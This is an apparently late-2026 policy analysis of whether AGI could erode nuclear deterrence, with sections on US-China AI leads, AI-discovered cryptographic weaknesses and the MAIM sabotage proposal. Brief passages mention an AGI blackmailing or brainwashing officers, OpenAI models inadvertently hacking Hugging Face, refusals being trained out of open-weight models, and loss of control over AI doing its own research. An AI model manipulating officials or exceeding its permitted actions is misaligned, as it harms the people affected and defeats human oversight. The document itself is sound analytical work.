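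This makes hacking the most plausible route. Aschenbrenner suggests that hacking alone might give the first superintelligences a decisive advantage, before anyone had built new weapons, and even imagines deactivating an enemy's nuclear weapons remotely. Winter-Levy, who doubts most such claims, considers cyberattack the biggest uncertainty. Even an attack that only delayed retaliation might give the attacker time to hunt down the submarines and trucks.

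Governments know that a shared network is dangerous. American nuclear command and control includes more than 150 separate systems, among them satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground, which might survive a direct nuclear hit. Engineers can disconnect the most sensitive computers from outside networks (air-gapping), and crews can check orders against codes printed on paper.

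Weisiger writes that an AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap, though the Stuxnet virus did get into an isolated Iranian uranium plant in the late 2000s, probably on a USB stick. People can also carry an attack across the gap. Fearon admits that he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AGI that could quickly brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge or the country's leaders. He adds that if one existed, nuclear weapons might not be among our five biggest problems.

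An attacker would also have to defeat the arrangements some countries have made to retaliate even after losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if it detected that the leadership was gone.

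Attackers can also have a single point of failure. If one AI interpreted every satellite image and the defender found a decoy that fooled it, the attacker would make the same mistake everywhere. If there were a 10 percent chance of this, the attacker's chance of complete success could not exceed 90 percent, however good its missiles were.

### Missile defence

A defence that could stop a few surviving missiles would make a first strike much more attractive. In the earlier example, an attack that destroyed 95 percent of launchers had a 0.6 percent chance of complete success. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the attacker's defences stop 90 percent of warheads, the chance that none gets through rises to 61 percent, even though the attack or the defence alone would almost certainly fail. Arguments that consider each way of disarming a rival separately can therefore overstate how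 secure its second strike is.

Getting to 90 percent would be very hard. The defender has less than half an hour to track missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from the decoys, and hit the warheads. Aschenbrenner cites one night in April 2024 when Israel and its allies intercepted nearly all of some 300 weapons from Iran, but more than half of those were slow drones, and Israel is a small country with few places to protect. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

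Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The usual economic objection is that decoys cost less than interceptors, so the attacker can always afford more of them. This objection is weaker if the defender's economy is many times larger, which is one way an economic windfall could become a military advantage. But the factories would take years to build, and rivals would notice.

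They could then find other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia, which has long worried about American missile defences, is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a country could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, perhaps along the same routes as illegal drugs. He writes that it "would really be something" if AGI could detect all such smuggling.

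These countermeasures might preserve deterrence but make the world more dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could explode by accident or be stolen, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent.

### Drone swarms

Aschenbrenner's strangest proposal is a force of millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that would sneak into an enemy's territory and sabotage its nuclear weapons. The drones would have to travel a long way on tiny batteries and communicate without being detected. Someone would also have to manufacture and position them. Fearon argues more generally that a plan with thousands of steps can fail at any of them.

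Cheap drones have already damaged part of a nuclear force, however. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to damage bombers at airfields thousands of kilometres from the front. Fearon cites the attack as evidence that weapons can be smuggled across a border. But the drones hit aircraft parked in the open at known bases and left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched.

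In ordinary battles, large numbers of cheap drones could matter a great deal. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines how AI might affect the contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and delegated command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. It advises the American military to use AI to field forces in large numbers, deceive opponents, delegate command and withstand cyberattacks.

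ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example in which 950 simple drones defeat 300 fighter jets. It uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. If each jet is nine times as good as a drone, the jets score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. The model squares the number of units because a larger force does more shooting and also gives the enemy more targets. If the drones could attack only a few at a time, they would lose that benefit and the jets would win easily.

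A country with AGI would therefore need factories as well as good designs, and a rival with more factories could offset some of its advantage. RAND's advice on deception also fits Geist's view that AI will not make everything visible.

### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this outcome to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, night sights and early stealth aircraft, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great a military advantage.

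The 1991 Gulf War shows that a large technological gap can make numbers almost irrelevant in conventional fighting. But the coalition bombed the Iraqis for more than five weeks before the ground war began, and many Iraqi units fought poorly. The coalition's weapons were also well established. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, so the US Air Force had years to train with it. An AGI might design a successor to the F-117 in an afternoon, but pilots or software would still have to be trained to fly it.

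More importantly, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. It did fire Scud missiles from mobile launchers at Israel and Saudi Arabia throughout the war. The coalition controlled the sky over a mostly flat desert and sent aircraft to hunt the launchers every night. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 of them. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed even one, and some of the targets had probably been decoys or ordinary trucks. Aschenbrenner cites this war as proof of what technology can do, but it is also one of the best examples of how hard it would be to disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

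The victory left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years. Weisiger adds that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Iraq after 2003 and in Afghanistan for reasons other than military weakness.

He expects that opponents would also adapt to any wonder weapon built with AGI. In Ukraine, drones became deadly and both sides responded with jammers and nets. A weapon that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's first target, so its owner has to keep replacing it. Weisiger thinks AI may even strengthen defenders, because attackers have to move, which makes them easier to see. Fearon makes a similar guess.

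Fearon and Weisiger both make an exception for surprise, to different degrees. Fearon thinks an AGI might greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a while, if it could remove every enemy intruder from its owner's networks while disabling the enemy's networks. China could use better targeting to disable American bases at the start of a war over Taiwan. Weisiger doubts that even a very good cyberattack would leave an enemy defenceless.

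### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

The cause of that strike is still unclear. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) and other press reports cite American officials who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part,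 if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The war is good evidence that AI can help an army attack very quickly, which a disarming strike would require. It is much weaker evidence that AI can find things an enemy is determined to hide, since many military targets are buildings that have stood in the same place for years. If the press accounts of Minab are right, an old record led to a strike on the wrong place. A similar mistake about a missile truck would leave the truck intact. Even a system that made one such mistake per thousand launchers would have about a one in ten chance of missing at least one of 100.

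### If AI advances faster than the countermeasures

The case for deterrence assumes that the threatened country has time to respond. Winter-Levy considers this the critical question, and accepts that a fast takeoff could create dangerous periods before a country fixes vulnerabilities in its forces. A new class of submarine, for example, takes well over a decade to design and build. The threatened country might not know its forces were vulnerable, because outsiders can't see an American intelligence agency start using a better AI to read satellite images.

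The attacker would also face delays. It would have to build the weapons, train people to use them and persuade its leaders to trust an untested plan. The defender could also take some countermeasures quickly. Soldiers can hang nets over a road in a day, and a government can send more submarines to sea within weeks.

A deeper disagreement is over how to reason about superintelligence. Fearon compares some arguments about it to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, there is no point in discussing policy, and no government could be trusted with it anyway. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They quote the political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who credit a superintelligence with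 powers traditionally ascribed to God.

Fearon's argument is persuasive for AI that improves on today's sensors, missiles and hacking tools, but it doesn't rule out an invention that nobody has thought of. A government planning to use such an invention would still have to risk its own cities on it working the first time, and Truman's government held back from attacking the Soviet Union even when the Soviets could not retaliate with atomic bombs.

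### Fear of a first strike

A rival can become dangerous even if a country cannot disarm it. Suppose a president believes his country will lose 50 cities if the enemy strikes first, but only 30 if he strikes first, because he will destroy some of the enemy's weapons. If neither side attacks, his country loses none. Counting only lost cities, he should strike first only if he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60 percent, since 60 percent of 50 is 30.

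Now suppose his advisers tell him that AI has improved his targeting, so that by striking first he would lose only five cities. He should then strike if he puts the chance of an attack above 10 percent. The enemy can do the same calculation and see that he has become more likely to attack. That gives it more reason to attack first, which gives him more reason to fear it. This can happen even if the advisers are wrong about the targeting, because the calculation depends only on what each side believes.

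Real leaders are more reluctant than this to start a nuclear war, and Fearon thinks a planned peacetime attack is unlikely. He worries more about reciprocal fear of this kind in an intense crisis or at the start of a war. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces. LawAI argues that countries would take serious risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. The winner of an AGI race could rule the world only if AGI threatened deterrence, and that threat would put everyone in danger, whoever won.

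A frightened government could order its forces to launch as soon as its radars detected an attack, before the enemy's missiles landed. That would protect its weapons but leave only minutes to spot a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was wrong, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Rendall and colleagues fear that a weaker state losing ground might hand such decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with Dead Hand.

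Safer precautions can also look threatening. A country worried about the surprise attack Pimpale describes could send its submarines to sea and its missile trucks into the forests. Its rival would then see empty bases in satellite images, just as it would if the country were preparing to attack.

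## How long real AI leads have lasted: models, chips and cryptography, 2025 to 2026

American companies built every model at the frontier of AI between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they still led in December 2026. But the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one by only seven months on average, which is too little time for anyone to build a missile defence or outgrow the world economy. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

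### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, into a single score for each model. To convert a gap in scores into months, an evaluator finds how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's current score. The scores rarely match exactly because companies release models only every few weeks or months.

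Suppose a Chinese company releases a model in December that scores 145, and the best American models scored 143 in March and 148 in August. The Chinese company is nine months behind if measured against the March model, but only four if measured against the August model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to the scores, which puts the gap in this example at seven months.

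The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so their progress is another guide to the gap. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January, compared with three months in an earlier study. The average difference in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take almost seven months. Either the best closed models improved unusually fast in early 2026, or the estimated lag depends heavily on the method.

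The gap looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart in spring 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found a gap of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent.

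A small gap in scores can still mean a large difference in error rates. If one model answers 95 percent of questions correctly and another answers 92 percent, the second makes 60 percent more mistakes.

The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Analysts thought it could bring China to within weeks of the United States (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Four days later, results came out from hacking tests by the British and American governments. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Another Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, had recently topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents. A defence ministry could have concluded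 from these results that China was level with the United States in programming but far behind in hacking.

### How followers catch up

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. It kept the training method secret. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well in mathematics and programming, and published a paper on how to train such a model. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1, so other companies could build on it without repeating the work.

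A company can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model. This is called distillation, and it costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American companies have since tried to stop the practice. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so rivals cannot distil a company's best model if the company keeps it to itself.

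Spies can target what a company doesn't sell. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Such documents might save a competitor some engineering work, though far less than a complete set of model weights would, like the one DeepCent steals in *AI 2027*.

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad that they could not import. In March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives in their suitcases, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training an AI model on rented Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to carry the results home.

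### Chips and export controls

America's lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in models. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent. The researchers could identify only a fraction of the world's machines, and Chinese owners have more reason to hide theirs, so China's share may be higher.

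If those figures are roughly right, a fivefold advantage in hardware has produced a lead of well under a year. Copying explains part of this, since a follower wastes less computing power on ideas that fail. Chinese companies have also designed leaner models and accepted somewhat lower performance, according to Bloomberg Intelligence analysts cited by ChinaTechNews.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules, then allowed them again a few months later. That December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

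A rule on renting computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that month. *The Business Times* quoted unnamed sources in November as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres.

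Less frequent releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the American frontier as the last. Suppose a company is four months behind on the day it releases a model. If it releases one every six months, it is ten months behind just before the next release, and seven on average. If it releases one every year, it is 16 months behind just before the next release, and ten on average.

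Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation would likely widen the gap to as much as nine months. That would be modestly longer than Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months, but much longer than the three or four months in some recent estimates. The change will take a while to show, because companies presumably trained most of this winter's models before the rule took effect. Over a longer period, the controls give Chinese companies more reason to buy chips from Huawei and other domestic makers.

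### The cryptography findings

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the encryption that protects the internet. Governments usually try to keep discoveries of this kind secret. Encryption hides bank transfers, diplomatic messages and military orders, so a government that could read other countries' secrets while protecting its own would have a large advantage.

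The companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been warning the government since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that their models were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

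In July 2026, Anthropic published some of its work in this field in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes improved attacks on a newer digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The NSA asked the companies to pause. Anthropic has been in a "holding pattern" since October and Google's research almost stopped in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research,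 NYT Reports* (2026) attributes that account to The Information. It also cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA wanted a small team in close contact with the agency to do any further research.

On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell below $52,000 that week. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found and reported the weaknesses. They wrote that the findings did not affect the American government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings but did not mention a pause. Two people familiar with the findings told the *Financial Times* that RSA-2048, which protects websites and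 online banking, remained secure.

### What a secret discovery is worth

A code-breaker's advantage lasts only while the other side keeps using the broken code. Britain hid its success against the Enigma machine for decades. The NSA instead publicly urged everyone to change their encryption, which gave up much of the advantage that the weaknesses might have brought. It presumably thought the United States had more to lose than to gain. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

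New encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Whoever first learned to exploit the weaknesses might therefore read years of old messages, and even a lead of a few months could produce valuable intelligence. If the companies' own estimate is right, a code-breaker would still need more computing power than most criminals and many governments could obtain.

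The government also gained considerable influence over a private discovery within a few months, apparently by asking. The NSA has proposed further controls, including security clearances for sensitive research, limits on what commercial customers can do, and a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements. VandeHei writes that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several AI models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Unlike Truman's government, which owned its bomb, today's government may be able to control a discovery made at an AI company without owning the company.

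### Would a pause preserve the lead?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks slowing the research would be a mistake, though she accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a weakness (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. She also argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. An adversary could find it independently while legitimate researchers waited. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

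The events of 2026 support her on independent discovery, since OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses within months of each other. But both are American companies with similar models and plenty of chips, so this is weaker evidence about what a Chinese company could do. Independent discovery has also happened across borders. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's code-breaking agency, GCHQ, devised a new form of encryption that the agency kept secret. In 1977 three researchers at MIT who didn't know about his work published essentially the same method, which became RSA.

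Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Foreign cryptographers at American companies could also lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, by contrast, said the government should decide who sees such research and when.

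Even if a pause didn't preserve a monopoly, it might be useful if it gave people time to replace vulnerable encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Whether that is soon enough depends on how far behind their rivals are. The table is based on the assumption that the American companies' models were good enough to find the weaknesses by July 2026.

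| China's lag | When a Chinese model would be as good |
|---|---|
| 3 months | October 2026 |
| 7 months | February 2027 |
| 14 months | September 2027 |

An equally good model might not find the same weaknesses, and Kimi K3's hacking score suggests that Chinese models may be further behind in some specialised skills. But Chinese researchers now know that the weaknesses exist. If the shorter estimates are right, they could have a capable model before most hospitals and banks have changed their encryption.

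One of Reuters's sources put the pause at Anthropic at nearly two months, and said some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind. If Chinese companies are working on the same problems at full speed, the pause may also have used up two-thirds of the American lead in this field.

### Models that companies held back

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and exploit them by itself. Anthropic first gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software.

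OpenAI had a model it considered similarly dangerous by September at the latest. That month, it announced that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's lead over its closest American competitor therefore lasted five months at most.

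China seems to have taken longer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared about three months after Mythos Preview and was still far behind the best American models at hacking. Restricting access to Mythos Preview may have slowed Moonshot, which could not distil hacking skills from a model it could not use. Moonshot may also have put more effort into the ordinary programming that its customers pay for.

Few people in the field expected the delay to last. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about AI-powered attacks on advanced systems, writing, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning in an open letter. They were especially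 worried about hospitals and water treatment plants (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

The companies that signed had an interest in selling defensive tools, but some had also seen the danger firsthand. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. Choosing customers carefully does not ensure that a company can control its own model.

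### Dangerous abilities in more hands

Open-weight models make AI abilities available to anyone, including people no government would want to have them. A company that sells access to a model can look for signs of misuse and close accounts. It can do neither once it has published the weights, and users can retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. If open-weight models generally stay about four months behind closed ones, defenders have roughly that long to prepare for an ability after it first appears in a closed model. The hacking tests suggest they may have longer for some of the most dangerous skills.

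A model's size offers only limited protection. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a criminal group can rent enough chips by the hour.

Small groups have already used AI to do work that once took a larger team. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a single hacker had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to help decide how much ransom to demand. That November it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work in an attack on about 30 organisations. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords that did not work. Both attacks relied on a closed model, so Anthropic was able to ban the accounts when it eventually noticed them. It could not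 have done that if the hackers had run a downloaded model on rented chips.

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. In a 2025 test of practical virology questions, OpenAI's model o3 scored better than 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. But the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks, and those with access to AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete the main sequence than those with only the internet. This fits Mitre's point that knowing how to build a weapon is a long way from building one. Models have improved much since then, so the result may be a poor guide to what a novice could do today.

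Diffusion also helps defenders. The companies behind the August letter wrote that AI was already giving them new ways to fix weaknesses, and a hospital can use an open-weight model to check its own software. But an attacker may need only one flaw that the hospital missed on an old machine. A rich country with good engineers will probably defend its systems better than a poor one, even if both can download the same model.

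Governments therefore face a conflict between preventing misuse and reassuring their rivals. If the United States restricts access to a model that can hack, both criminals and the Chinese army have to wait for it. Publishing the model would give China less reason to fear an American monopoly, but it would also let any criminal group get a copy. China could easily see American restrictions on AI much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch plan, even when the United States is mainly worried about crime.

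## Sabotage and preventive attack: the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A country that feared for its nuclear forces could try to stop the AI project that threatened them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that great powers will do this, and argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without losing its own cities.

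Their argument has four steps:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. If the rival controlled it, the rival could dictate terms to everyone else. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger.
2. The projects that might produce superintelligence are hard to hide and easy to damage, because they need enormous data centres and chips from a handful of factories.
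3. States will therefore disable such a project before it succeeds. They might begin by corrupting a training run and go on to bomb data centres if that failed.
4. Since every state expects this, none will dare to bid for dominance.

The proposal is partly a forecast and partly advice. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the world is already approaching such a standoff. They want governments to make it safer by discussing which projects would provoke an attack, allowing inspections, and starting any sabotage with mild measures so that the other side can back down.

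### A model of preventive attack

The argument rests on a commitment problem, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose two states divide something they both want, such as influence over Asia. The state that is behind in AI now holds a share w. It thinks its rival will make a breakthrough with probability q, after which its own share would fall to v. An attack would harm the attacker by an amount c, measured in the same units, and would prevent the breakthrough with probability s.

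If the state does nothing, it expects to end up with w − q(w − v). If it attacks, it expects w − (1 − s)q(w − v) − c. Attacking is better when

s × q × (w − v) > c

The left side is the loss the attack can be expected to prevent. Suppose the state holds half of what is at stake (w = 0.5), would keep only a tenth after the breakthrough (v = 0.1), and has an even chance of stopping it (s = 0.5). A missile strike with an expected loss of 0.2, because it might start a war, is not worthwhile even if the breakthrough is certain. Covert sabotage with an expected loss of only 0.02 is worthwhile once the chance of a breakthrough passes 10 percent.

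The table shows how high that chance must be for attacks of different costs. The last two columns each change one assumption.

| Cost of attack | Basic case | State would keep 0.4 after the breakthrough | Attack works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 25% | never pays | never pays |
| 0.10 | 50% | never pays | never pays |
| 0.20 | never pays | never pays | never pays |

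The leader would prefer the situation in the third column. It could promise to leave its rival a share of 0.4, and if the rival believed this, it would have no good reason for most attacks. But the leader could still take that share after the breakthrough, so the rival has reason to distrust the promise. The leader could instead pay its rival in advance. In the basic case, with a 50 percent chance of a breakthrough, the rival expects to gain 0.08 from covert sabotage, so a payment of that size should satisfy it. But the leader also has reason for distrust, because the rival could take the payment and still sabotage it in secret.

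AI might offer a new way to make promises binding. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney suggests that the United States could train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a model without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself. China would also need a way to check that the rule was there and that it worked, and even the developer might not be sure of that.

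Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also estimates how likely MAIM is to happen. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects that, he sees a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these estimates put the chance of MAIM at about 25 percent.

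### How dangerous a rival's lead would seem

Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence is also an argument against MAIM. A state that could still destroy its rival's cities after the breakthrough would keep much more than a tenth of what it had, so sabotage would be worthwhile only if the state lost little by it.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney add that no country may ever get far enough ahead to dominate the others. China has stayed within months of the United States and could probably steal a model. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that theft also counts as MAIM, since it narrows the gap that makes a rival dangerous. If so, the mildest form of MAIM is ordinary espionage, which does not destroy anything.

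In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single advance would let a country dominate. He thinks most gains will take years to become usable, because people must test the discoveries and manufacture the products.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a gap of a few months could become enormous once AI did all the research on its own successors. They call this "intelligence recursion" and point out that leading AI companies are planning for it, so a government cannot base its security on the hope that those companies are wrong.

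That is a good reason for governments to worry, but it does not show that they do. When Mazarr wrote in early 2026, American officials thought the United States was ahead and would stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI well mattered as much as inventing it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for lack of concrete evidence. They note that this complacency makes preventive war less likely but also makes governments more likely to underestimate the danger of losing control.

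The possibility of losing control strengthens the case for sabotage in one respect, because a leading state's promise to behave well is worthless if that state cannot control its own AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even allies of a state that began an intelligence recursion would be right to feel threatened.

### Seeing it coming

A threat to sabotage a rival's project works only if the rival knows what would trigger the sabotage and the threatening state can tell when the trigger has occurred. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research".

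Companies are approaching that line gradually. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude already led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026. If China had threatened to act at 100 percent, it would have to decide whether 90 percent was close enough and find out the actual figure, which even Anthropic can only estimate. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem, because a state can approach a limit in steps too small to justify a war.

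David Abecassis examined MAIM for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. His *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that Hendrycks's red line comes far too late. An AI that writes ordinary software during the day could start improving its successor that evening on the same chips. A rival would have to notice the change and respond before the work was finished. Even developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and better tools can make it much more capable after training.

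Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most forecasts, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Ord's work on generation times supports them, since a company has to train each new model before that model can help build the next. But a state could act only in the time left after its spies had noticed the recursion, its analysts had agreed and its leaders had decided.

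They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that although no Russian pilot knows exactly what would make a NATO country shoot him down, Russia is more cautious than it would be if no NATO country ever did.

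Deterrence can clearly survive some vagueness, but in these examples the dangerous act is easy to observe. Everyone would know that the lights had gone out or that a jet had crossed a border. If a company let its AI take over the last tenth of its research, however, people outside the building would see no change.

Miles Brundage's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* explains which parts of an AI project outsiders can see. Governments can estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips and large data centres need a lot of money and electricity. It is harder to know who is using that computing power, because a company may rent a data centre in another country. It is harder still to know what it is being used for, because from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks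 much like one answering customers' questions. Better algorithms also let a developer do more with the same chips.

Brundage suggests that countries account for how they use their chips. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so if a country could show how it had used 95 percent of its chips' time, inspectors would need to worry only about the remaining 5 percent, which he calls "dark compute". Whether 5 percent was safe would depend on how good the country's algorithms were.

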